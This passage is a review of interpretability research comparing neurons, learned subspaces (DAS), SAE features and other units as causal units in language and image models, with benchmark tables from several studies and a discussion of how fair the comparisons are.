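The evidence for neurons and the evidence for subspaces come mostly from different models, tasks and layers. A direct comparison has to use each kind of unit to look for the same variable in the same vectors. Mueller and colleagues do this in the causal-variable track of their benchmark, using Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small.

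In the benchmark's addition example, 30 + 47 has no carry, so patching only its carry value into 17 + 25 should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. Each benchmark entry specifies a vector in the network, a way of rewriting that vector in new coordinates, and a list of the coordinates that supposedly hold the carry. The test replaces the listed coordinates with their values from 30 + 47, converts the vector back and checks whether the model answers 32. Neurons, directions and SAE features can all be written in this form, so the benchmark can test them on the same pairs of sums.

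### How a mask selects neurons

Mueller and colleagues compared four sets of coordinates. Neurons are the vector's own coordinates, which in most of these tasks belong to the residual stream. Principal components are perpendicular directions computed without labels. The first points along the greatest variation in the activations, and each later one points along the greatest variation that remains. The SAE features come from SAEs that other researchers had trained and published. DAS learns new directions for each variable.

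Neurons, principal components and SAE features exist before the search starts, so the only task is to choose among them. Mueller and colleagues do this with a mask, which has one adjustable number m for each coordinate. During training, a coordinate takes the share

sigmoid(m/T)

of its value from the source and the rest from the base. Gradient descent raises m wherever a larger share makes the predicted answer more likely. Meanwhile T falls from 1 to 0.01, which forces a decision. At the start, a coordinate with m = 0.5 takes 62 per cent of its value from the source and one with m = −0.5 takes 38 per cent. By the end, the same two coordinates take practically everything and practically nothing.

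The mask evaluates all the neurons together, so it can find groups that ranking neurons by their individual effects would miss. It is also a much stronger baseline to compare with DAS than the search over neighbouring neurons in Geiger and colleagues' original experiments.

### Scores on questions and sums

Two of the tasks are multiple-choice questions, one about the colours of objects and one about school science. Mueller and colleagues look for two variables in each task, the position of the right answer and its letter. Suppose the base question has the options A gray, B black, C white and D brown, and the answer is D. The source question labels its options K, L, M and N, and its answer is L. Patching only the position from the source to the base should make the model answer B, the letter of the base question's second option, while patching the letter should make it answer L.

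For each layer, the researchers tried a few token positions and kept the best. The table gives the IIA in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable | Model | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours: position | Gemma 2 | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Colours: position | Llama 3.1 | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
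| Colours: position | Qwen2.5 | 78 (100) | 60 (99) | 54 (100) | – | 49 (99) |
| Colours: letter | Gemma 2 | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| Colours: letter | Llama 3.1 | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Colours: letter | Qwen2.5 | 86 (95) | 46 (94) | 22 (76) | – | 35 (99) |
| Science: position | Gemma 2 | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
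| Science: position | Llama 3.1 | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Science: letter | Gemma 2 | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
| Science: letter | Llama 3.1 | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| Addition: carry | Gemma 2 | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Addition: carry | Llama 3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

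DAS has the highest average in every row except the carry in Gemma. Its lead over neurons ranges from 3 to 40 points. SAE features average lower than plain neurons in all ten rows where both have a score. Principal components beat neurons only on the position in science questions. Principal components did especially badly on the colour questions, probably because they were computed from only about 100 examples.

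At the best layer, neurons beat DAS in four rows, but three of those rows concern the answer's letter. Copying the whole vector at the last token of the last layer must transfer the answer, since the model computes its output from that vector. A high best-layer score for the letter is therefore weak evidence that a method has isolated it. The averages across layers are more informative. DAS separated the letter from the position in nearly every layer of Gemma, while copying the whole vector usually transferred both.

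Mueller and colleagues also tested attention-head outputs in GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John. Here the score is the squared error between the predicted and actual logit difference, so lower is better. For the position of the repeated name, DAS (2.20) and neurons (2.22) practically tied, while whole heads scored 2.45. For the name itself, DAS scored 2.08, neurons 2.35 and whole heads 2.82.

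### The carry that may not exist

The choice of sums explains much of DAS's apparent modest success on the carry in Llama. Half of the pairs differ only in the carry. For example, with 17 + 75 as the base and 11 + 71 as the source, the tens digits are the same and both sums end in 2. Removing the carry should turn 92 into 82, but 82 is also the source's own answer, so a patch that copies the source's finished tens digit also passes.

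The other half are random pairs, such as 17 + 25 with 30 + 47, where moving the source's tens digit would give 72 instead of 32. DAS failed completely on these pairs in Llama, and Mueller and colleagues concluded that the signal it had found was probably the tens digit of the answer. They judged the scores in Gemma no better than chance. A patch that did nothing would score about 25 in this task, because it would be right on the random pairs where the two carries are equal, which is about half of them.

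These models may not use a carry, or they may represent it in a form that no linear subspace can isolate. Either way, the failure is further evidence that DAS can't fit a subspace to every variable researchers propose.

### Changing a city's continent but not its language

A patch can change the intended variable and damage other variables without anyone noticing. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset to detect such damage. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. A city, for example, has a country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

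Suppose the base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source is a sentence about Tokyo. A patch for the continent should change "Europe" to "Asia". The same patch on "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". The share of patches that change the target attribute as predicted is the cause score, and the share that leave the other attributes alone is the isolation score. The final score is

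(cause + isolation) / 2.

A patch that does nothing scores about 0 for cause and 100 for isolation, so its final score is about 50. Scores in the 50s are therefore only slightly above what a patch gets for doing nothing.

Huang and colleagues tested the methods on the residual stream of Llama 2 7B, at the last token of the entity's name. They held out a quarter of the entities or a quarter of the prompts for testing, and reported results from the best layer.

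| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Subspace found by a probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Neurons, trained for isolation too | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, trained for isolation too | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Ordinary DAS is trained only to change the target attribute. Whichever attribute of a city it was trained on, the subspace it found also changed the continent and the time zone. Adding isolation to the training goal, so that other attributes should stay unchanged, reduced this problem and raised the score on new prompts by 8.3 points, compared with only 4.1 points for neurons. A subspace can be rotated to avoid unwanted attributes, but a neuron that encodes several attributes can't be split.

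All five methods trained with labels had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. The cause may be the model itself, which might compute one attribute from the other. Separation also depended on the layer. With the best method, the isolation score for a city's country rose from 0.5 in layer 8 to 0.8 in layer 16.

The low score for SAE features in this table may partly reflect how they were chosen. Huang and colleagues chose SAE features and principal components with a linear classifier, which picks whatever predicts the attribute, but chose neurons by the effects of patches. Mueller and colleagues included three of the city attributes in their benchmark and removed this difference by using masks for all three kinds of ready-made coordinates. Their scores are again averages over layers, with the best layer in brackets, and a patch that does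 nothing would again score about 50.

| Attribute | Model | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | Gemma 2 | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Continent | Llama 3.1 | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country | Gemma 2 | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| Country | Llama 3.1 | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
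| Language | Gemma 2 | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
| Language | Llama 3.1 | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

DAS scores highest in every row, by both measures. Even when the same method selects both, SAE features average 1 to 4 points below neurons, a gap similar to that in the earlier study. At the best layer in Gemma, SAE features score only one point above neurons on continent and language.

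### Adding a non-linear step

In 2025 the organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, invited other researchers to improve on these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Only one team entered the causal-variable track, with two extensions of DAS. One passes the coordinates through the tanh function, which maps every number to between −1 and 1. The other uses both tanh and a small MLP, which lets the coordinates mix.

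For cities in Llama, tanh alone raised the average over layers from 75 to 84 for the continent, from 58 to 70 for the country and from 63 to 72 for the language. The version with the MLP scored 83, 70 and 72, so its extra flexibility didn't help there. It did help with the position in colour questions, where the average rose from 77 to 81 in Llama and from 78 to 81 in Qwen. The score for the carry didn't improve. It was 53 with tanh and 54 with ordinary DAS.

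Arad and colleagues write that the MLP is active only during training, so the gain doesn't necessarily mean that Llama stores these attributes non-linearly. If the final patch uses ordinary directions, the gain shows that the usual training had missed better subspaces. Arad and colleagues also warn that very flexible maps can find variables that the model doesn't have, a problem that Sutter and colleagues had proved in general. They ask for further checks before anyone concludes that the model has the variables these methods find.

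### Regions instead of directions

DAS uses the same directions throughout a layer's activation space. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) divides that space into regions, each with its own centre and a few directions. Suppose a layer of two neurons places European cities around (1, 5) and Asian cities around (5, 1). If Paris is at (1.2, 5.3), its position is the European centre plus an offset of (0.2, 0.3). Replacing the European centre with the Asian one while keeping the offset moves Paris to (5.2, 1.3), among the Asian cities.

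The method, called a mixture of factor analysers, learns the centres and directions without labels. Shafran and colleagues' main analysis used between 1,000 and 32,000 regions, with ten directions in each. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, and others covered a theme, such as film genres. For the benchmark, a mask then selected among the centres and local directions, as it had among neurons.

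| Variable | Model | Local regions | SAE features | Neurons | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | Gemma 2 | 85.7 | 71.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Continent | Llama 3.1 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Country | Gemma 2 | 60.0 | 56.1 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Country | Llama 3.1 | 62.8 | 57.6 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Language | Gemma 2 | 64.0 | 58.9 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Language | Llama 3.1 | 67.3 | 56.8 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
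| Colours: position | Gemma 2 | 80.2 | 64.9 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Colours: position | Llama 3.1 | 70.5 | 65.6 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

Local regions did better than SAE features in all eight rows and better than neurons in five. This is notable because the other units learned without labels, principal components and SAE features, had usually done worse than neurons.

The narrow wins over DAS on the continent are less secure. Shafran and colleagues scored their own method on the benchmark's validation data and took the other methods' scores from Mueller and colleagues. In Llama, they list DAS at 81.1, but the benchmark's table lists 83, which would put DAS ahead. They also trained their method on the benchmark's training data, which may explain some of its lead over SAEs trained on general text.

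A follow-up test in Gemma measured what the regions contribute by letting the mask choose only centres. The city scores hardly changed, at 86 for the continent, 59 for the country and 64 for the language, but the score for the position in colour questions fell from 80 to 39. So a patch can change a city's attributes by moving the activation to another region, but the position of an answer depends on differences within a region. Neither a catalogue of regions nor one of directions would describe both well.

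### Is the comparison fair to neurons?

On the training pairs, a perfect search for subspaces would do at least as well as a search for neuron sets of the same size, but the benchmark didn't match the sizes. Mueller and colleagues limited DAS to 16 directions for the answer's position and the carry, an eighth of the vector's dimensions for city attributes, and half of them for the answer's letter. They didn't penalize the size of a mask, so it could select any number of neurons.

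The difference in size therefore favoured neurons. It could explain why they did better than DAS on some best-layer scores for the letter, where copying the whole vector is the perfect solution and DAS could copy only half. It also makes the subspaces' higher scores for position more convincing. In Llama's residual stream, 16 directions out of a possible 4,096 averaged 77 at isolating the position in colour questions, while the mask, which could select any number of neurons, averaged 66. A better search might find better neurons, since Mueller and colleagues did not tune any of the methods exhaustively.

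DAS had the advantage of more adjustable numbers. A mask for a Llama vector has 4,096, while a subspace of 16 directions has about 65,000 and one with half the vector's dimensions has more than 8 million. For the colour questions, DAS fitted a subspace of this larger size to only about 300 training examples, so it could easily fit accidents of the training data.

Testing on separate examples guards against this, and both studies did so. In Huang and colleagues' study, the size of DAS's lead over neurons depended on how the test examples differed from the training data. On new prompts about familiar entities, DAS scored 7.5 points higher, or 11.7 when both methods were trained for isolation. On new entities, the leads were 4.3 and 6.4 points. Some of the advantage seems to come from fitting the particular entities in the training data, such as cities and verbs, but more than half of it remains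 on new entities.

Another important difference is how the methods use labels. DAS uses them to build directions for the variable in question, while a mask can only choose among existing units. Mueller and colleagues treat DAS as an upper reference point for methods that learn without labels and weren't surprised that it did best. Its lead over SAE features reflects both the different unit and the training of that unit for the task.

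The comparison of SAE features with neurons is cleaner, because both use the same mask and the same labels. Its one flaw is that the benchmark keeps the SAE's reconstruction error for the base input in place during the patch. If some of the information about the continent is in that error, no choice of SAE features can transfer it. This limitation comes from the SAEs themselves, so anyone who uses them to control a model will face it too.

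Results for other subspaces help separate the effect of the choice of unit from the effect of training. Principal components, which are a rotation of the neurons, usually did worse than the neurons themselves. A subspace found by a probe scored about the same as neurons on Huang and colleagues' tests. The gain comes from fitting directions to the effects of patches rather than from just leaving the neuron axes, so it matters a lot whether those effects hold on new examples.

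### Why 200 neurons can still be enough

These scores seem to conflict with the circuit of about 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, the model Mueller and colleagues also used. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes an even smaller circuit in Pythia-1B, with 18 neurons and one attention head, but doesn't claim it is the complete mechanism.

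Part of the explanation is that the two studies use "neuron" for different things. Arora and colleagues use MLP activations, whereas the benchmark uses coordinates of the residual stream or of attention-head outputs, where there is much less reason to expect a variable to line up with individual coordinates. The agreement circuit could also include neurons from every layer and token position, while each benchmark patch replaces part of one vector or, in GPT-2, part of the output of a few attention heads.

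The studies also measured different things. Arora and colleagues looked for neurons that can preserve the choice of verb when everything else is set to its average, while Mueller and colleagues looked for units that can be used to change one variable without affecting the others. A small example shows how a set of neurons can pass the first test and fail the second, even in a single layer.

Suppose two neurons hold A + B and A − B. A is 1 for a plural noun and −1 for a singular one, and B is 1 for a definite noun phrase and 0 for an indefinite one. The verb form depends on the sum of the two neurons, which is 2A. Another part of the network depends on their difference, which is 2B. The base is "the car", with A = −1 and B = 1, so the neurons hold (0, −2). The source is "cars", with A = 1 and B = 0, so they hold (1, 1). We want to change the base from singular to plural and keep it definite.

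| What the patch takes from the source | Neurons after the patch | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (1, −2) | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Neuron 2 | (0, 1) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Both neurons | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Direction (0.71, 0.71) | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 |

If we keep these two neurons and fix all others at their averages, the network still chooses the right verb every time, so the two neurons form a perfect circuit for agreement. But no choice of neurons gives the result we want, because copying both also makes the phrase indefinite. The direction changes A to 1 and leaves B at 1.

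A score for agreement alone would not reveal this, since the verb doesn't depend on B. Arora and colleagues suspected something similar in one of their neurons, which seemed to respond to definiteness as well as number. They came closest to testing isolation with a single question about Dallas, where suppressing the "Texas" group changed the state but the model still named a capital. Neither study measured how well a mask over MLP activations would isolate a variable compared with DAS in the same place.

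## What image models show

Researchers debated the role of single units in image models well before they studied large language models this way. The main experiments, from 2013 to 2020, used convolutional networks, an older design than the transformer. They still matter because they tested directly whether the neuron axes are special, by rotating a layer and by ablating random directions as well as neurons.

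A convolutional network slides small sets of weights, called filters, across an image. Each filter produces one number at every position, which usually passes through a nonlinearity such as ReLU. The resulting grid of numbers shows where the filter's pattern occurs. Vision researchers call a filter and its grid a unit, which is one neuron repeated at every position. A direction is a weighted sum of units, with the same weights at each position. The nonlinearity gives these layers a privileged basis.

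### Random directions that look meaningful

In 2013, researchers usually interpreted a unit by looking at the images that activated it most. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) did this for single units and then for random directions. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one unit were 0s, 5s and 6s with a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction were 2s with a loop at the lower left. The top images also looked related in both cases in AlexNet, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. They concluded that single units are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer.

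However, they judged by eye whether the images had something in common and gave no score. Bolukbasi and colleagues later found with BERT that such patterns are weak evidence that a unit or a random direction means anything.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a measurement. They assembled images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours to lamps, mostly marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the level that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions, and highlighted the parts of each image above that level. They then scored the match with each concept as

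(area in both the highlighted part and the concept) / (area in either),

with the areas summed over the images. If a unit highlights 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 2,000 and the overlap is 500, the score is 500/2,500, or 0.2.

A unit counted as a detector of its best-matching concept if its score was above 0.04. The threshold is stricter than it sounds, because units highlight so few pixels that high scores are often impossible. If a concept covers 5 per cent of the pixels, a unit that highlights nothing else can score at most about 0.1.

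Bau and colleagues tested the neuron axes using the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. They applied a random rotation to the layer's outputs and scored the new coordinates as if they were units. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, and partial rotations caused smaller drops. The rotated layer was just as useful for classification, since later weights could undo the rotation exactly. In a longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), rotation significantly reduced interpretability in both networks tested.

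The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers had different standards for what counts as meaningful. Szegedy and colleagues looked at a few top images per direction and accepted any resemblance among them. Bau and colleagues used all image positions with activations in the top 0.5 per cent and accepted only concepts on their list. A random direction typically gives each of 256 units a weight of about 1/16. Its highest readings may come from images that strongly activate a few of the more heavily weighted units, and such images could look alike. Slightly lower readings can come from many mixtures of units, which would prevent a close match with any one concept.

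The test counts only matches to listed concepts, for both units and rotated directions, so the choice of list could explain the 80 per cent drop only if random directions matched unlisted concepts unusually often. The 2017 result is the stronger evidence, and it favours the neuron axes over random ones, but it doesn't show how the neuron axes compare with directions chosen to fit a concept.

### How many filters does a concept need?

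In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) made that comparison with the same labelled images and an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each concept, they found the single filter that best marked the concept's pixels, then learned a weighted sum of all the filters in the layer to mark the same pixels. In a second task, they used weighted sums of the filters' average activations to decide whether an image contained the concept.

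In the last convolutional layer, the learned combinations of filters matched or beat the best single filter for 75.7 per cent of concepts when marking pixels and 88.1 per cent when classifying images. Many of the exceptions had too few examples to learn good weights. Of the 133 concepts for which the combination did worse at classification, 103 had at most 20 positive training images. Combinations helped even with simple concepts such as colours, where they scored up to four times as high as single filters.

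To find out how many filters a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi kept only the filters with the largest weights and learned new weights for those. In marking the pixels that show a concept, performance peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. In classifying images, about 15 filters were nearly enough for scenes, and performance on most other categories levelled off by 50. On the pixel task, performance on materials and parts fell when more filters were added. Fong and Vedaldi attributed this to unstable training, so these figures are rough estimates.

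The best single filter for a concept often missed it. On many images that contained a dog, for example, the best dog filter marked none of the dog's pixels, often because its activation never passed the threshold. Filters also responded to more than one concept. One in the last convolutional layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In the first layer, around 15 per cent of filters were the best single filter for at least 20 concepts on the pixel task.

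Still, the single-filter view was partly right. By the third layer, a filter's score on its own was significantly correlated with its weight in the combination for about 80 per cent of concepts. Training also seemed to affect how distributed the concepts were. Combining filters improved results by a factor of two to four in networks trained with labels, and by a factor of five to six in networks trained without them.

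The three studies are consistent with each other if a unit's axis is usually better than a random direction but worse than a learned combination. Neurons also ranked between the two on many of the language tasks. But the weights that Fong and Vedaldi learned are a kind of probe, so they don't show how many filters the network itself uses.

### Damage that averages away

Two studies from 2018 used ablation to find out whether a network depends on its selective units. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit favours one class:

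selectivity = (mean activation for its top class − mean for all other classes) / (sum of those two means).

A unit whose activation averages 8 on pictures of dogs and 2 on all other pictures has a selectivity of (8 − 2)/(8 + 2), or 0.6. The researchers then set each unit to zero and measured how this changed the network's loss on test images.

Selective units were no more important than others. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, ablating highly selective units did no more damage than ablating others.

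Morcos and colleagues suggested that selective units might even harm a network and that studying them might be misleading. They also found that networks that generalise well rely less on individual units. They trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, and the five that did best on new images were less affected by ablation than the five that did worst. However, they tested only selectivity for whole classes, and warned that their results might not apply to units selective for features such as wheels or fur.

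Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy hides the damage done by removing a unit. When they removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of places, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Averaged over all 365 classes, those two losses lower accuracy by only 0.1 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that one unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

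The largest loss among 365 classes can be high by chance, because each class had only 200 test images and almost any change to a network alters some answers. As a control, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions instead of units, by applying a random rotation to the layer, setting one rotated coordinate to zero and then undoing the rotation. In both AlexNet and ResNet18, a newer 18-layer network, the worst-hit class lost more when they removed units than random directions. This control makes their result much more convincing, and it adds causal evidence to the earlier finding that rotation destroys concept detectors.

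They also confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts its effect on overall accuracy but predicts its effect on the worst-hit class well, so the two sets of results are compatible. The argument from averaging works best for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. It explains less about digits and CIFAR-10, because with ten classes, a 20-point loss on one class lowers overall accuracy by 2 points, which is easier to notice.

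When Zhou and colleagues trained a network with dropout, randomly switching off half of the last convolutional layer's units in each training batch, the network depended much less on any one of those units. It also had fewer units that matched a concept, and its accuracy was 2 per cent lower. Single units in the previous layer became more important. So the importance of single units in a convolutional network can depend on how the network is trained.

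### Twenty units for a ski resort

Recognizing a class may depend on a small set of units even if no single unit is decisive. Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time choosing the one that most reduced accuracy on a given class. Averaged over the classes, removing five units lowered accuracy by about 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had almost no effect. They don't describe using separate images to choose the units and to measure the drop, so some of it may come from choosing units that happened to matter for those particular images.

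Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, avoided that problem by ranking units on training images and testing the sets on new ones. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a 16-layer network that they trained on the same 365 kinds of places. For each class, they measured how accurately the network distinguished it from all the others in a balanced test, where guessing scores 50 per cent. The table gives their results for ski resorts, in per cent.

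| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| The 4 most important | 64.0 | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| The 492 least important | 77.7 | 2.1 |

The four most important units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them eliminated more than half of the network's advantage over guessing, and removing all 20 eliminated almost nine tenths. Keeping only those 20 preserved almost nine tenths, so the set does well on both completeness and faithfulness, although it makes up less than 4 per cent of the layer. The result also holds for other classes. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units lowered its accuracy to 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

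This is the strongest evidence from image models that small sets of neurons can support a decision. But it concerns one decision at a time, and sets for different classes share units. The units that matched concepts best were those that mattered to many classes, which makes sense for a snow or tree detector. Bau and colleagues did not compare the 20 units with a learned subspace of 20 dimensions or fewer, so we don't know whether such a subspace would have done better.

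Adversarial attacks provided evidence that didn't come from removing units. These attacks make a network misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for people to notice. When an attack made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom, activity fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in units for beds, heads and sofas. Over 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those already identified as important to the original class or the false one. The attacks weren't designed to target particular units, so this result is useful independent evidence that those units matter.

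### Trees and doors in an image generator

Bau and colleagues also changed units in a generative adversarial network, which turns random numbers into realistic images. A generator unit that is active where a tree appears can't be detecting the tree, because the image doesn't exist yet. But the unit may not cause the tree to appear either, so they changed units to test whether they do.

In a generator trained on photographs of churches, researchers chose the 20 units out of 512 in one layer that best matched trees in the finished images. Setting these to zero reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3 per cent over 10,000 images. The images stayed about as realistic, the generator filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden, and other objects did not change. The 20 units therefore help to draw trees, but other units can draw them too, since almost half of the tree pixels remained.

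They then forced 20 door units to a high activation at chosen positions. This usually added a door when the position was on a building, especially where there was already a window, and the door's size and style suited the surroundings. It almost never added one in the sky or on a tree. Activating the units is therefore enough to produce a door only in a suitable context, which other parts of the network must supply.

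Bau and colleagues chose these units for their meaning rather than their measured effect, and the interventions still worked, whereas most of the interventions that Huang and colleagues based on GPT-4's descriptions of neurons failed. One likely reason for the difference is that Bau and colleagues matched units against marked pixels in many images. Making trees appear or disappear is also a simpler change than replacing one fact with another.

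### What may not carry over to transformers

Most of these tests measured the outputs of convolutional layers with a ReLU. The closest equivalent in a language model is the MLP activations, not the residual stream, so we can't infer from an 80 per cent loss of detectors under rotation in AlexNet how much meaning residual-stream coordinates would lose. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens, also have a residual stream.

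The image and language studies also count units differently. In VGG-16, each unit in the last convolutional layer covers 14 × 14 positions, so removing the 20 ski-resort units changes up to 3,920 activation values. Arora and colleagues counted the same neuron at two words as two units, and counting that way would make the ski-resort set much larger. It makes sense to treat a convolutional filter as one unit because it uses the same weights at every position, but the 20 units are not directly comparable with the 200 neurons in the agreement circuit.

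These researchers mostly ablated units instead of patching them. Removing the snow unit makes ski resorts harder for the network to recognise, but this doesn't show that later layers use the unit's value to determine whether there is snow. To test that, researchers could copy the unit's values from a photograph of a snowy hill and insert them while the network processes a photograph of the same hill in summer. If later layers do use the unit this way, the network should become more likely to answer "ski resort", and its recognition of trees and houses should not change. The door experiment comes closest to this test, but the researchers forced the units to a fixed high level instead of copying values from another image.

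### Neurons, SAE features and subspaces in newer models

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) measured how precisely they could change the output of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, by altering one neuron or one sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature. Between 10 and 15 per cent of both the neurons and the features were steerable, but the SAEs provided thousands more steerable units because they had many more features than there were neurons.

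Joseph and colleagues also suppressed selected features to make CLIP less sensitive to misleading cues. This improved its performance on three tasks, including resistance to typographic attacks, in which text in an image misleads the model about what the image shows. The result supports using SAEs in practice, but it doesn't show that a typical feature is a better causal unit than a typical neuron. Researchers also disagree about whether SAE features are easier to understand. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites studies on both sides and calls the evidence inconclusive.

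Single SAE features can also have very small effects. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested eight selected features from a network that identifies aircraft. Suppressing one of these everywhere in an image lowered the logit of the correct class by 0.098 on average, compared with almost zero for random features. Suppressing it only locally lowered the logit by 0.007. Blurring parts of the image had much larger effects. This suggests that the features pick out regions that matter, but that the evidence is spread over many features and positions. The paper did not test sets of 20 features, so this result doesn't contradict the one on ski resorts.

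Disabling units can have large effects that are not specific to one input or task. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) ranked the neurons of large vision-language models, which take both images and text, by their activations and gradients. Masking the top neurons made the models produce meaningless text for any input. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) selected sparse autoencoder features linked to particular events in a robot's task. Zeroing features one at a time in OpenVLA, a robot-control model, showed that three features accounted for nearly all of the drop in success. But success fell almost as much on tasks that the features were not supposed to affect. The models in both studies needed the selected units, but this tells us little about what those units represent.

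A patch can also fail because the researcher patched the wrong part of the image. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test with coloured squares, in which patching should make the model confuse the left square with the right one. Replacing the entire vectors at the squares' positions did not reliably change the answer at any layer. When the researchers also replaced the vectors for the strips of background around the squares, the answer switched immediately. Choosing better neurons or a better rotation could not have fixed the first patch, because the squares' own positions did not hold enough information about their order.

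*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) trained vision transformers to decide whether two objects are the same, and used a form of distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for separate subspaces for colour and shape. In one test, the base image has two identical objects, and so does the source image, but in another colour. Patching the source colour into just one of the base objects should change the answer to "different". A patch that merely copied the source's answer would fail this test, because the correct answer for both original images is "same".

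None of these studies compares neurons, SAE features and learned subspaces for the same visual variable in the same layer, as Mueller and colleagues did for language. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) comes close in one respect, because it uses both DAS and patches of individual components. The researchers taught Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, new words from images and tested whether it treated them correctly as singular or plural. They used DAS to find one direction in the residual stream and a gradient-based ranking to choose which components to patch. But they applied the two methods at different places in the model, and the variable was grammatical number rather than a property of the image, so the study can't show which unit best explains how a model represents visual properties.
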